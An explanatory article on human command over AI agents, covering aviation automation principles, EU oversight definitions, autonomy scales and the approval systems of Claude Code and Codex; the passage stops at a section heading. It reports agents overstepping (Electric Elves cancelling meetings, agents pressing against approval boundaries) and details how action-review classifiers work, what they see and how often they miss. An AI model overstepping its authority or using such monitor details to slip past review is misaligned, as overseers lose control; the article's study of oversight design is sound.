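# Human command over AI agents: who decides, when the agent must ask, and who answers for the result

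## What it means to be in command of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as files, browsers, payments or code. With a browser and a card number, for example, an agent can buy a train ticket, rather than just answer a question about fares as a chatbot would. Somebody therefore has to decide what the agent may do alone, which decisions people keep for themselves, how they can take authority back, and who answers when something goes wrong. "Human-in-command" describes arrangements in which people make these choices and answer for the results. An older form of the idea exists in aviation, and European policy bodies later used the phrase for AI with a meaning that only partly overlaps with the one pilots use.

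Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to keep its stockroom full. The agent counts what is left, compares prices at three suppliers, fills in the order and pays. The owner has told it to buy ordinary consumables and to get the practice manager's approval before placing any order over €500. The agent prepares a €900 order for gloves. The manager glances at the total and clicks "approve". A pallet of gloves arrives in the wrong size, and the supplier won't take it back.

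The agent carried out the purchase and the manager authorised it. The bill goes to the practice, and the staff will take their complaints to the owner, who set the arrangement up. When a person does the shopping, one employee may well choose the gloves, place the order and explain the mistake afterwards, but with an agent these roles are split. If the order had come to €400, the owner's standing instruction would already have covered it, so nobody would have authorised that particular order, but somebody would still have had to answer for the gloves.

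The owner here is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. The manager is a *reviewer*, who approves, refuses or changes what the agent proposes. In a one-person business, one person would be both. *Delegation* means giving an agent authority to make decisions of a stated kind within stated limits, in this case buying consumables from three suppliers, up to €500.

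Three more terms describe where people stand in relation to the agent's decisions. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve or make each decision of a given kind before it takes effect, as the manager does with large orders. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene; that would describe the small orders if the manager kept the order list open and could cancel from it. With a *human in command*, people decide whether, when and how to use the system at all, what it may decide alone and when that authority ends. The dental practice can have all three at once, for different decisions. (Engineers have also drawn up finer scales of autonomy.)

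Outside this vocabulary, people use "human in the loop" loosely. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the term to any AI system that includes human feedback or intervention as part of its operation. In machine learning, according to IEEE's *Human In The Loop*, it typically covers people who label data or review outputs, whether the model is being trained, being evaluated or already running. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a human in the loop even if no human has a say over anything its agent does for a customer.

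### Billings and the pilot in command

The fullest early account of what command over automation requires comes from aviation, in Billings's (1991) report for NASA, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. By then, automated aircraft were at least as safe as their predecessors, and warning devices had sharply cut the number of crashes in which crews flew working aircraft into the ground. But the interaction between crews and their automation had begun to cause a new class of accident. At Detroit in August 1987, a Northwest crew skipped the checklist that would have told them their flaps and slats were still retracted. The automatic takeoff warning, which should have caught the omission, stayed silent, and 154 people died. Airlines had fitted such devices as a backup, but the devices had worked so dependably for years that pilots had begun to treat them as the first line of defence. The Air Transport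 Association, the American airlines' trade body, complained that nobody had a scientifically based philosophy for deciding which tasks belong to the machine and which to the pilot, and Billings tried to supply one.

Billings assumes, rather than argues, that pilots will continue to bear the ultimate responsibility for a safe flight. He notes that US regulations give the pilot in command "essentially unlimited authority" to make that possible. From this he derives the axiom that the human operator must be in command. This step relies on a principle familiar from human organisations, that people who must answer for an operation need the power to direct it. His more practical reason is that automation fails, and digital devices fail unpredictably, so somebody has to notice the failure, correct its effects and keep the aircraft flying until the system recovers. Designers must therefore never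 let automation put an aircraft into a state that the crew could not manage if the automation then failed.

Billings derives a chain of corollaries from the axiom. To command, the operator must be *involved*, which means having an active role. That role can be flying by hand or managing the people or machines to whom the commander has delegated control, but the commander must not become remote from the work. Billings thought that several mishaps, including one to a China Airlines 747 near San Francisco, happened at least partly because crews had become too distant from the details of what their machines were doing. He recommended giving pilots meaningful tasks throughout a flight and warned against invented ones.

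To be involved, operators must be *informed*. Commanders who don't know how the operation is going intervene at arbitrary moments, and their decisions approach guesswork. Too much information is at least as dangerous, in his view, because it buries what matters. Commanders also need to know the state of the automation as well as the aircraft, just as a captain watches for signs that the copilot is unwell.

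Operators need to be informed mainly because automation is fallible, so they must be *able to monitor* it. Aircraft systems of the time usually alerted the crew only after redundant computers had disagreed or a function had failed, with an instruction for the pilot to take over. A pilot who has not been following what the system is doing cannot take over without delay. Billings wanted crews to see continuously whether a system was working and what it had produced.

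Monitoring in turn requires the automation to be *predictable*. A person watching a machine can spot a fault only as a departure from their mental model of how it normally behaves. Billings describes autopilots that were working properly but approached a selected altitude so fast that pilots doubted they would level off in time. The pilots stepped in to slow the climb, which cancelled the function that would have levelled the aircraft at the right height.

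A further corollary is that the automation must be able to monitor the operator, because people make mistakes too. It might, for example, question an impossible waypoint. The operator and the automation must also know each other's intentions, because neither can tell whether an action is a mistake without knowing its purpose.

The derivation is conditional, which is easy to forget when people quote the axiom by itself. If pilots are to remain responsible, they need command, and command requires everything further down the chain. Someone who would rather hold the manufacturer responsible, for example, can accept every step without accepting the conclusion. By the same reasoning, an organisation that gives a person the title of commander, but neither the information nor the time to follow what the system is doing, has weakened its own ground for holding that person responsible.

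### Why full autonomy falls outside

Billings excludes fully autonomous systems from human-centred automation by definition, because people have no critical role in such a system once its designers have finished it, so the corollaries have no one to apply to. The definition alone would not persuade someone who wanted a pilotless airliner, and Billings also addresses the question of why we shouldn't build a machine that does the entire job.

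In 1991, Billings defended human command partly on the grounds that aviation is not a fully controlled environment. Weather changes, air traffic control breaks down, and aircraft fail in ways their designers never imagined, as a United DC-10 did at Sioux City in 1989 when an engine failed catastrophically. People can pick signals out of noise, reason under uncertainty and argue by analogy from old cases to new ones. Billings thought that computers could do none of this outside narrow domains, and perhaps never would. Current AI models reason about a very wide range of unfamiliar problems, so a defence of human command that rested only on the limits of 1991's computers would now be weak.

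In the other part, Billings held that a machine that overrules its operators is unacceptable as long as they remain responsible for the outcome, however technically feasible it is. He also put the burden of proof on the designers of automation that bypasses people. Because such automation reduces people's ability to recover from its failures, its designers should first have to prove conclusively that it has no failures or inadequacies from which people would need to recover. This allows full autonomy in principle, but the standard is very demanding.

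Billings's principles fit AI agents well except on predictability. In a short passage on artificial intelligence, he suggested that decision-making systems should probably not be adaptable, because a system that adapts is harder to predict. He acknowledged that captains cope with inexperienced copilots who learn on the job, but thought they would probably trust a machine less when they could not see how it worked. An AI agent is useful because it adapts, so the owner of the dental practice cannot foresee which supplier it will choose or how it will react to a broken website.

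Billings wrote that the operator needs to know both a system's normal behaviour and the range of behaviours open to it. For an agent, most of the predictability has to come from that range. The owner can't predict the order, but she can know that the payment card will decline anything above €500 without the manager's code. She can rely on that limit, which the card issuer enforces, more than on an instruction in the agent's prompt, because the agent's compliance with the instruction is one of the things she would like to be able to predict.

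### The European definitions

The phrase "human in command" entered European AI policy through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other civil-society groups. On 31 May 2017, the EESC adopted *Artificial Intelligence*, an own-initiative opinion on the consequences of AI for the market, employment and society. In the EESC's press release, its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called for a human-in-command approach in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". She said she meant more than technical control, because people should also decide "if, when and how" AI enters everyday life, including which jobs, kinds of care and medical decisions to hand over. Her explanation is thus more about choosing where to use AI than about the constant supervision that "at all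 times" might suggest.

The commander in this picture is a society choosing what to delegate, whereas for Billings it was a single captain in a cockpit. But Muller also used the word more narrowly. In Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, she divided decisions by risk. People should make the high-risk ones, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine could make others, provided that a human could explain its reasons, and she wanted a human "in command" for these. Billings similarly required that automation be able to justify its actions to the pilot on request, which he called accountability, but Muller wanted a person to be able to give the explanation.

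Nine months after the opinion, EU commissioners announced an expert group on AI, and Muller, as EU Reporter recorded, welcomed the announcement as a full answer to the committee's requests. The High-Level Expert Group presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April 2019, and named the three "human" approaches as ways to achieve proper oversight. The exact definitions stand in a footnote to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the Commission issued the same day:

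| Term | The European Commission's definition |
| --- | --- |
| Human-in-the-loop | A person intervenes in each of the system's decision cycles, something the Commission calls "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases |
| Human-on-the-loop | The capability to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation |
| Human-in-command | The capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation |

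The Commission adds that human-in-command can include deciding not to use the system in a given situation, setting how much discretion people have during its use, or making sure that people can override its decisions.

The first definition is ambiguous when applied to agents. An agent that orders gloves may take forty small steps, and a "decision cycle" could mean each click or the whole order. If it means each click, the Commission is right to doubt that approval is feasible, but if it means the whole order, approval is practical for the few orders that matter. This ambiguity is a good reason to define the term, as above, by the kind of decision that needs approval.

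The meaning of "on the loop" also varies between fields. The Commission's version includes intervention at the design stage. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, uses the term for a supervisor who monitors a system in operation and can override it. It also uses "over the loop" for an operator who has strategic oversight but lacks detailed control and may know too little to judge when to intervene. Some arrangements called human command would fit that description better.

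In July 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its guidelines into a questionnaire for organisations, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). It repeats the definitions nearly word for word but omits the remark that intervention in every cycle is often impossible or undesirable. Assessors tick as many of the three arrangements as apply. The group evidently regarded them as arrangements that can be combined, not as successive levels, and an organisation does not give up human command by putting a reviewer in the loop.

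### Command over use and approval of acts

Command can mean two different powers. The first is *command over use*, which means deciding whether a system runs at all, for what purposes, within what limits and until when. Muller's "if, when and how" refers to this power. The second is *approval of acts*, which means keeping the right to accept or reject particular things the system proposes to do, as when a pilot must consent before the flight computer changes the route. The Commission's definition of human-in-command is mostly about use, but it also mentions overriding a decision, which is a power over particular acts.

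The dental practice shows that a person can have command over an agent's use without approving its acts, or the reverse. Suppose the owner drops the manager's approval, gives the agent a card with a €2,000 monthly limit and reads the statement at the end of each month. She approves no orders, but she has command over use because she chose the agent, set the limit and can cancel the card at any time. Now suppose she instead keeps the manager's approval for large orders. The manager can refuse any of those orders, but he has no command over use because he did not choose the agent, cannot change the €500 threshold and has no authority to switch the agent off, even if twenty bad orders have convinced him that it is useless.

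Aviation divides the two powers in much the same way. Billings mentions airlines that disabled one of the autopilot's modes on newly delivered aircraft to give crews fewer options to deal with. The airline decided which automation its pilots would have, and the pilot in command, despite that unlimited authority, could use only what the airline had left enabled.

Each power can become a formality in its own way. Approval of acts is worth little if the reviewer sees only a total and a button, and people's attention also tends to fade when they approve things all day. Billings's advice for future flight computers suggests what meaningful approval involves. The pilot would see the consequences of a new clearance before accepting it, would have to consent actively to any change of plan, and could negotiate one element, such as the altitude, without having to take or refuse the whole. If the manager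 had been able to see and change the glove size, the practice might have saved €900.

Command over use becomes nominal when the person who holds it sets the terms once and then stops paying attention, or when the system acts before anyone could withdraw its authority. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, examines a severe case, autonomous weapons that act faster than people can follow, or so slowly that the order was given long before. Devitt considers whether people can authorise such actions in advance, through a contract that covers a future context. The owner's standing instruction is a small civilian version of that contract. Through it, she can authorise a €400 order she never sees, but only to the extent that she understood, when she gave the instruction, what kinds of order it would allow.

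## How decisions are divided between an agent and the people over it

So far, the owner of the dental practice has the agent place small orders alone and ask the manager before placing large ones. She could also have it announce each order in the morning and place it at noon unless somebody objects. It could ask the dentists which brand of glove they prefer and then make the choice itself, or it could recommend an order and leave the buying to the manager. These arrangements differ most when the person the agent contacts doesn't reply.

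| Form | Who starts the decision | If nobody answers | What record remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts and reports | The agent, under a standing instruction | The action has already happened | A report after the fact, which someone may or may not read |
| Acts unless vetoed in time | The agent, by announcing an action and a deadline | The action goes ahead | The announcement and any veto |
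| Consults | The agent, by asking a question | The agent waits or uses its own judgement, depending on its instructions | The question, the answer and what the agent then did |
| Proposes for approval | The agent, by preparing a specific action | Nothing happens | The proposal and a named person's yes or no |
| Only advises | Usually the person, by asking | Nothing happens unless the person acts anyway | The advice, plus whatever the person records about the act |

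A manager can stop a €900 order of gloves under either a veto rule or an approval rule, but if he is on holiday, the gloves arrive only under the veto rule. If he doesn't veto an order, there is also no sign of whether he agreed to it or never opened the message. When an agent consults a person, that person supplies a fact or a preference and the agent still decides, so a manager who answers "nitrile, please" has not approved any order.

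### Ten levels, four stages and five roles

Engineers have ranked ways of dividing decisions between people and computers since at least 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) still cites the scale as a canonical example. In its usual modern wording, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up, it acts without consulting the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, does so only if asked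 at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

Approval and veto are one step apart on the scale. Consultation has no level of its own because it concerns who supplies the knowledge for a decision, and the scale ranks only how much of the decision the computer makes.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so an average across the stages may not describe any of them. A dental practice's agent, for example, counts stock, compares prices and works out when the gloves will run out, all without supervision. It then suggests one order, and it needs approval before paying more than €500.

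A newer scale ranks agents by the role left to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates five such roles by giving the same research request to the same agent, with the same tools, under each one. An *operator* plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or completes code. A *collaborator* edits a shared plan, splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A *consultant* comments on the agent's plans and drafts but cannot directly take over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck, for instance at a login screen, or needs a signature for something consequential. An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

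The differences between these roles can be small in practice. Before writing a report, the agent asks a person in the consultant role what it should look like, but tells a person in the approver role that it has chosen bullet points and waits for approval.

The essay's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let an agent with only a calculator run unattended. If that is right, a better model does not by itself justify moving up the scale. A single autonomy number also doesn't measure how much harm an agent can do. The calculator agent is near the top of the scale but can do almost no harm, while an agent with a browser and a bank login may be lower and do a great deal.

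The essay nevertheless proposes *autonomy certificates*, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may run. Each certificate would apply to a stated set of tools and a stated environment, and the developer would have to renew it when either changed. That deals with the calculator problem, but not with an agent that makes different decisions at different levels, as the dental practice's does. Nor would a buyer learn from the certificate how long a veto window stays open or whether the approver understands what is on the screen. The essay itself observes that an agent that needs one click of approval to earn money carries about the same risk as one that needs none. A list of decisions, showing how each is divided between the agent and the people over it, would be longer than a certificate and more useful.

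### When the person doesn't reply

A research group at the University of Southern California learned how much it matters what an agent does when its user doesn't reply, after putting an office system called Electric Elves into daily use in about 2000 (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*). Each member of the group had a software agent, named Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and put people forward for presentations. Friday's hardest regular task was judging whether its user would make it to a meeting on time. The user generally knew better than Friday, but was often out of reach.

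At first, each user's Friday agent learned from that user's past answers when to act and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself. Performance improved, but one agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the limit had forced it to choose. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time.

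The group replaced the single handover with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, which plans in advance who holds the decision and for how long. H(5)A, for example, means that the human has five minutes and then the agent decides. A further kind of step, D, buys time by changing the circumstances, as when Friday moves the meeting back by a quarter of an hour. The researchers could then calculate the expected value of each strategy. For H(T)A, if the quality of each party's decision stays constant, it is

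EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [h − w(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] [a − w(T)]

Here h and a are the expected values of the human's and the agent's decisions, w(t) is the loss from waiting until time t, p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and F(T) is the probability of a reply by the deadline T. The integral covers the cases where the human replies in time, and the last term covers those where the agent has to take over.

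Invented numbers show what went wrong with the five-minute rule. Suppose the user's answer is worth 10, waiting subtracts 1, and there is a 60% chance of a reply within five minutes. If Friday's own guess is worth 4, asking first and guessing only if no reply comes yields 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6, which is better than guessing at once. But if Friday might wrongly cancel a meeting with the division director, so that its guess is worth −20 on average, the same rule yields −3. Now suppose Friday can respond to silence by postponing the meeting once, which subtracts 2 but raises the overall chance of a reply to 95%. The value is then 6.7, because Friday has to guess in only one case out of twenty.

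How well a time-out works therefore depends on the decision that follows it. Where the agent would decide badly, the fallback should be a low-stakes, easily reversed action that still lets the person decide. Scerri and colleagues judged that the revised agents chose sensibly over several months of round-the-clock use. Their users still wanted guarantees that did not depend on the calculation, so the researchers added constraints that let a user forbid or require particular actions by Friday.

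In robotics, a person and a machine can share control instead of passing it back and forth. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, describe *blending*, in which the machine combines its own commands with the person's. In their example, someone steers a wheelchair towards an exit while a robotic vacuum cleaner wanders around the room, and the software changes the person's course only as much as safety requires. Purchasing agents can rarely do the same, because an invoice is either paid or not. The nearest equivalent is for the agent to draft a proposal that the manager can edit.

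### Decisions the instruction did not foresee

Instructions to an AI agent can't cover every case. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, started from the same problem in contracts between firms. Because the parties can't specify what to do in every circumstance, somebody must have the right to decide in the circumstances they left out. Grossman and Hart called this the *residual right of control* and identified it with ownership of the asset. An AI agent's owner can keep this right, so that decisions her instructions don't cover come back to her, or she can give it to the agent, which may then do anything she has not forbidden.

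In the economic theory, who should hold the residual right, the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, depends largely on incentives. A firm invests more in a project when it will control what becomes of it. A software agent invests nothing of its own, so this argument gives it no claim to the right. Letting an agent decide what its instructions don't cover needs a practical justification, such as that no one can be reached in time.

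*Meaningful Human Command*, by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, takes its title phrase from Devitt but bases the idea on *mission command*, a practice that goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander states an operation's purpose, desired outcome and acceptable risk, and sets constraints. Subordinates work out how to achieve the outcome and use their initiative when plans fail. Similarly, a drone that received its purpose and limits beforehand can continue when the enemy jams its radio link, whereas one whose operator must approve each act becomes useless.

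Mission command also depends on subordinates understanding what the commander would have wanted. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment of which mission command principles machines can meet. In it, competence and the acceptance of risk are applicable, mutual trust is not, and shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative are marked "Yes and No". A machine is more likely to misread a broad intention and exceed its limits as the situation gets more complicated. In a dental practice, no jammed radio link cuts the owner off from the agent, and most surprises in the stockroom can wait until morning, so the owner can keep the residual right with very little inconvenience.

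### The steps of a shared decision

A shared decision starts with a *scope of authority*, which sets out which actions the agent may take, with which suppliers or files, up to what amount and until when. It also states who may change these limits. Software should enforce the limits where it can, as the dental practice's card issuer does. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the program enforces them rather than the model.

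When something needs a decision, the agent makes a *proposal*, which should contain both the exact action and a summary. Because the agent may have written the summary, Anthropic tells users reviewing a blocked action to go by the command itself.

The next step is to *check* the proposal against the scope and the facts. Something other than the proposing agent should do this. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, which describes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to judge whether the proposed action should run.

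*Authorisation* is permission to act, given by a standing instruction or by a person entitled to give it. It should cover only what that person meant to allow. *Execution* must match what the person authorised. If the price of the gloves rises from €480 to €530 between the check and the payment, the order has to go back for approval. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code can refuse an action if an add-on script has changed its details since the review.

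The *record* should show the proposal, the rule or person that authorised it and what happened, so that someone can later tell a bad instruction from a bad decision. *Escalation* covers cases where the check fails or nobody replies, and it needs a next person to ask, a deadline and a fallback. Mirsky and colleagues point out that handing someone a decision is ineffective if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it.

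*Withdrawal* ends the agent's authority, but actions already under way are harder to deal with. An owner who cancels the agent's mandate at ten o'clock also needs to know about the order it placed at nine. Claude Code had a small version of this problem. When an administrator switched off its automatic approvals, sessions that were already running kept the approvals until the sessions ended. Anthropic later changed the program so that the new setting applies to running sessions too.

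### A purchasing agent and four decisions

Suppose the owner of the dental practice writes these steps into her arrangement. The agent may buy consumables on a fixed list from three suppliers, up to €500 per order and €2,000 per month, until the end of the year. The monthly cap is there because the per-order limit alone would allow forty orders of €400. The manager may approve larger orders, and only the owner may change the terms. Two suppliers take the practice's card. The third sends invoices, which the agent pays by bank transfer to the account on file.

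On Tuesday the agent finds two boxes of masks left, compares prices and prepares an order for €180. A small program confirms that the item and the supplier are on the lists and that the total fits both limits. The owner's standing instruction authorises the order, so the agent pays without messaging anyone. The log shows the stock count, the three prices, the rule that covered the order and the supplier's confirmation. The manager reads the week's orders on Friday, and if one was wrong he can return the goods and ask the owner to tighten the rule.

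The agent then finds a fourth company that sells the same masks for 30% less. Buying even one box there would exceed its authority, so it sends the owner a recommendation. The manager can't approve the company, because a new supplier changes the terms for every later order. The agent lists the prices and delivery times, and notes that it couldn't find out whether the company accepts returns. If the owner never replies, the agent keeps using the three approved suppliers, and the practice pays somewhat more for masks than it had to.

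In March the agent forecasts heavy use of gloves and prepares an order for €900. The request to the manager shows the size, the quantity, the price per box, the current stock, the forecast and the terms for returns, and he can change the size or the quantity before he approves. The manager is on leave, so after four hours the request moves on to the owner, who is busy with patients all day. The gloves will run out on Thursday, so at noon on Wednesday the agent buys a week's supply for €250, which its standing authority already allows. It attaches the receipt to the pending request so that whoever opens it will know about the purchase. This is a D step in the sense used for Electric Elves, because it gives the manager another week to decide, at the cost of an extra delivery charge. The agent may not place the €900 order without approval, however long it waits for a reply.

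Then an email arrives, apparently from the supplier that sends invoices, with a new bank account for future payments. The current invoice is for €60, well within every limit, but a wrong account number would misdirect every later payment as well, and bank transfers can be very hard to recover. The owner has therefore given the agent no way to edit payment details. The agent suspends payments to that supplier, forwards the email to the manager and lists the invoices that are waiting. The manager phones the supplier on the number in the practice's own files, not the one in the email, and enters the new account himself if the supplier confirms it. If he does nothing, the invoice stays unpaid and the supplier will soon phone him.

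### Claude Code

Coding agents pose the same problem much more often, since they can run hundreds of commands in a day, some of which could destroy work or expose a password. Claude Code originally required the user, by default, to approve every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this default was safe but prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

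That arrangement is still available as Manual mode, one of several modes the user can choose. In plan mode, the agent normally researches the task and writes a plan, but it may not edit files until the user approves the plan. The user can change the plan in a text editor before approving it. When approving it, the user also chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent proceed. Another mode blocks every action that would otherwise prompt the user, so the agent can do only what needs no approval or what the user has allowed in advance. This mode leaves the residual right with the user, and it suits unattended jobs because the session never waits for a response.

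Users and administrators can add rules to any of these modes. A "deny" rule blocks an action, an "ask" rule makes the program ask for approval, and an "allow" rule normally lets the action through. Anthropic's program applies them in that order, so a deny rule overrides an allow rule.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justified the change partly with a test in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on every plan for sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, but organisations that use its special configuration for health data still start in Manual mode.

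Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows most reading and ordinary edits inside the project folder, where the user can inspect the changes afterwards. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. The model reasons through a case only if the filter flags the action. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. In a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the two stages together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone.

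The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. When Anthropic gave the classifier more information, it performed worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. When the classifier saw only the actions, it blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

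By default the classifier blocks more than twenty kinds of action, including running code straight after downloading it, deploying software to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk, granting access permissions, and merging a code change that no human has approved. Anthropic divides the blocking rules into two tiers. A user can lift a *soft* block by asking for the specific action. For example, "force-push this branch" permits the agent to overwrite that branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. A *hard* block applies whatever the user says. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is hard-blocked, so a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard blocks.

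Restrictions work more loosely than permissions. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent thinks the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost if Claude Code drops old messages to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule when a restriction must be guaranteed.

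When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Approving the prompted action restores auto mode. Users can't change these limits. If an unattended run has nobody to prompt, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

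Claude Code has a separate procedure for commands that would delete something like the user's entire home directory. In the terminal, auto mode shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and if the user doesn't answer in time, Claude Code refuses the command. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. Under Friday's five-minute limit, by contrast, the agent made the decision itself when the user didn't answer.

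Claude Code can also hand parts of a job to subordinate agents. A subordinate receives its task where a user's instruction would normally appear, so every task looks authorised to it. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's original request. It also reviews the subordinate's actions during the work and its report at the end.

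### Codex

OpenAI begins from a fence around the agent. OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex: a *sandbox*, which the operating system enforces and which limits the files and networks the agent can touch, and an *approval policy*, which determines when it must ask. Under the usual policy the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Under a stricter one it also asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and under a third it never stops for approval. (Claude Code has a sandbox too, which users can combine with auto mode.)

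In OpenAI's documented settings, the user answers Codex's approval requests by default but can assign eligible ones to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

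Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. It gets the exact request, the agent's visible messages and the relevant results of the agent's actions, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. The added context should help the reviewer judge unusual requests, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's own account of what it is doing, which Anthropic chose to exclude. Neither company has published a comparison that isolates the effect of this choice.

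After a refusal, the main agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer examines the retry and may still refuse it if the policy does not allow that kind of action even with the user's consent. If the review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone does not show the action is unsafe.

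OpenAI's own engineers work under a rule much like the dental practice's rule on suppliers. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the agent may reach expected internet addresses, cannot reach prohibited ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. If too many routine actions go to the reviewer, OpenAI advises users to change the boundary, for example by adding a folder the agent regularly needs, before considering teaching the reviewer to approve more. The reviewer can't make that change because it only rules on requests to cross the existing boundary.

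## How the stakes of an action set the point at which an agent must ask

The dental practice's agent must ask before it spends more than €500. A program can easily enforce that limit because a price is easy to measure, but the owner cares about how much harm a wrong order would do, and price is a poor guide to that. The agent could buy a €60 box of latex gloves without asking, yet those gloves could put a patient with a severe latex allergy in hospital. It would have to ask before placing a €900 order for safe gloves, even though ordering the wrong size would only cost the practice money.

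*Criticality* means how bad a wrong action would be, given its severity, its reach and how far people can undo it. The time people have also matters, but in a different way from these three factors.

### Severity, reach, reversibility and time

*Severity* is how badly a mistake hurts each person it affects, and *reach* is how many people or systems it affects. The mistake with the latex gloves is severe but reaches only one patient. If the agent texts the wrong opening hours to all 4,000 patients, the reach is wide, but most of them lose nothing and a few waste a trip. The size of the slip doesn't predict either severity or reach. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) points out that standard accuracy scores treat a misread letter in a paragraph much like a misread amount, even if 1,250.00 has become 12,500.00.

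*Reversibility* is how fully and how easily people can undo an action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organisations deploying agents, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails outsiders. It also notes that an action may be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract. The dental agent can delete an order from the practice's records in a second, but the supplier may still insist on payment.

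Whether a mistake can be reversed does not determine how serious it is. If the agent deletes the appointment book and the practice has last night's backup, the staff will recover nearly everything, but they will have a dreadful morning. An email that misspells a supplier's name cannot be unsent, but the mistake is trivial.

*Time available* means both how long people have to catch a mistake before it becomes permanent and how long the agent can wait before the delay does harm. A bank is more likely to recover a payment to a fraudster within the hour than a month later, so the same transfer is easier to reverse in a practice that checks its account every day than in one that reads a monthly statement. When the agent can't wait long, asking can be the wrong choice. If the medicine fridge fails on Saturday night and the agent waits until Monday for permission to call a repair firm, the practice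 loses the medicines. IMDA suggests denying actions by default when the agent can't reach a human supervisor, which is right for a change of bank details but not for the fridge repair.

### How frameworks sort actions into tiers

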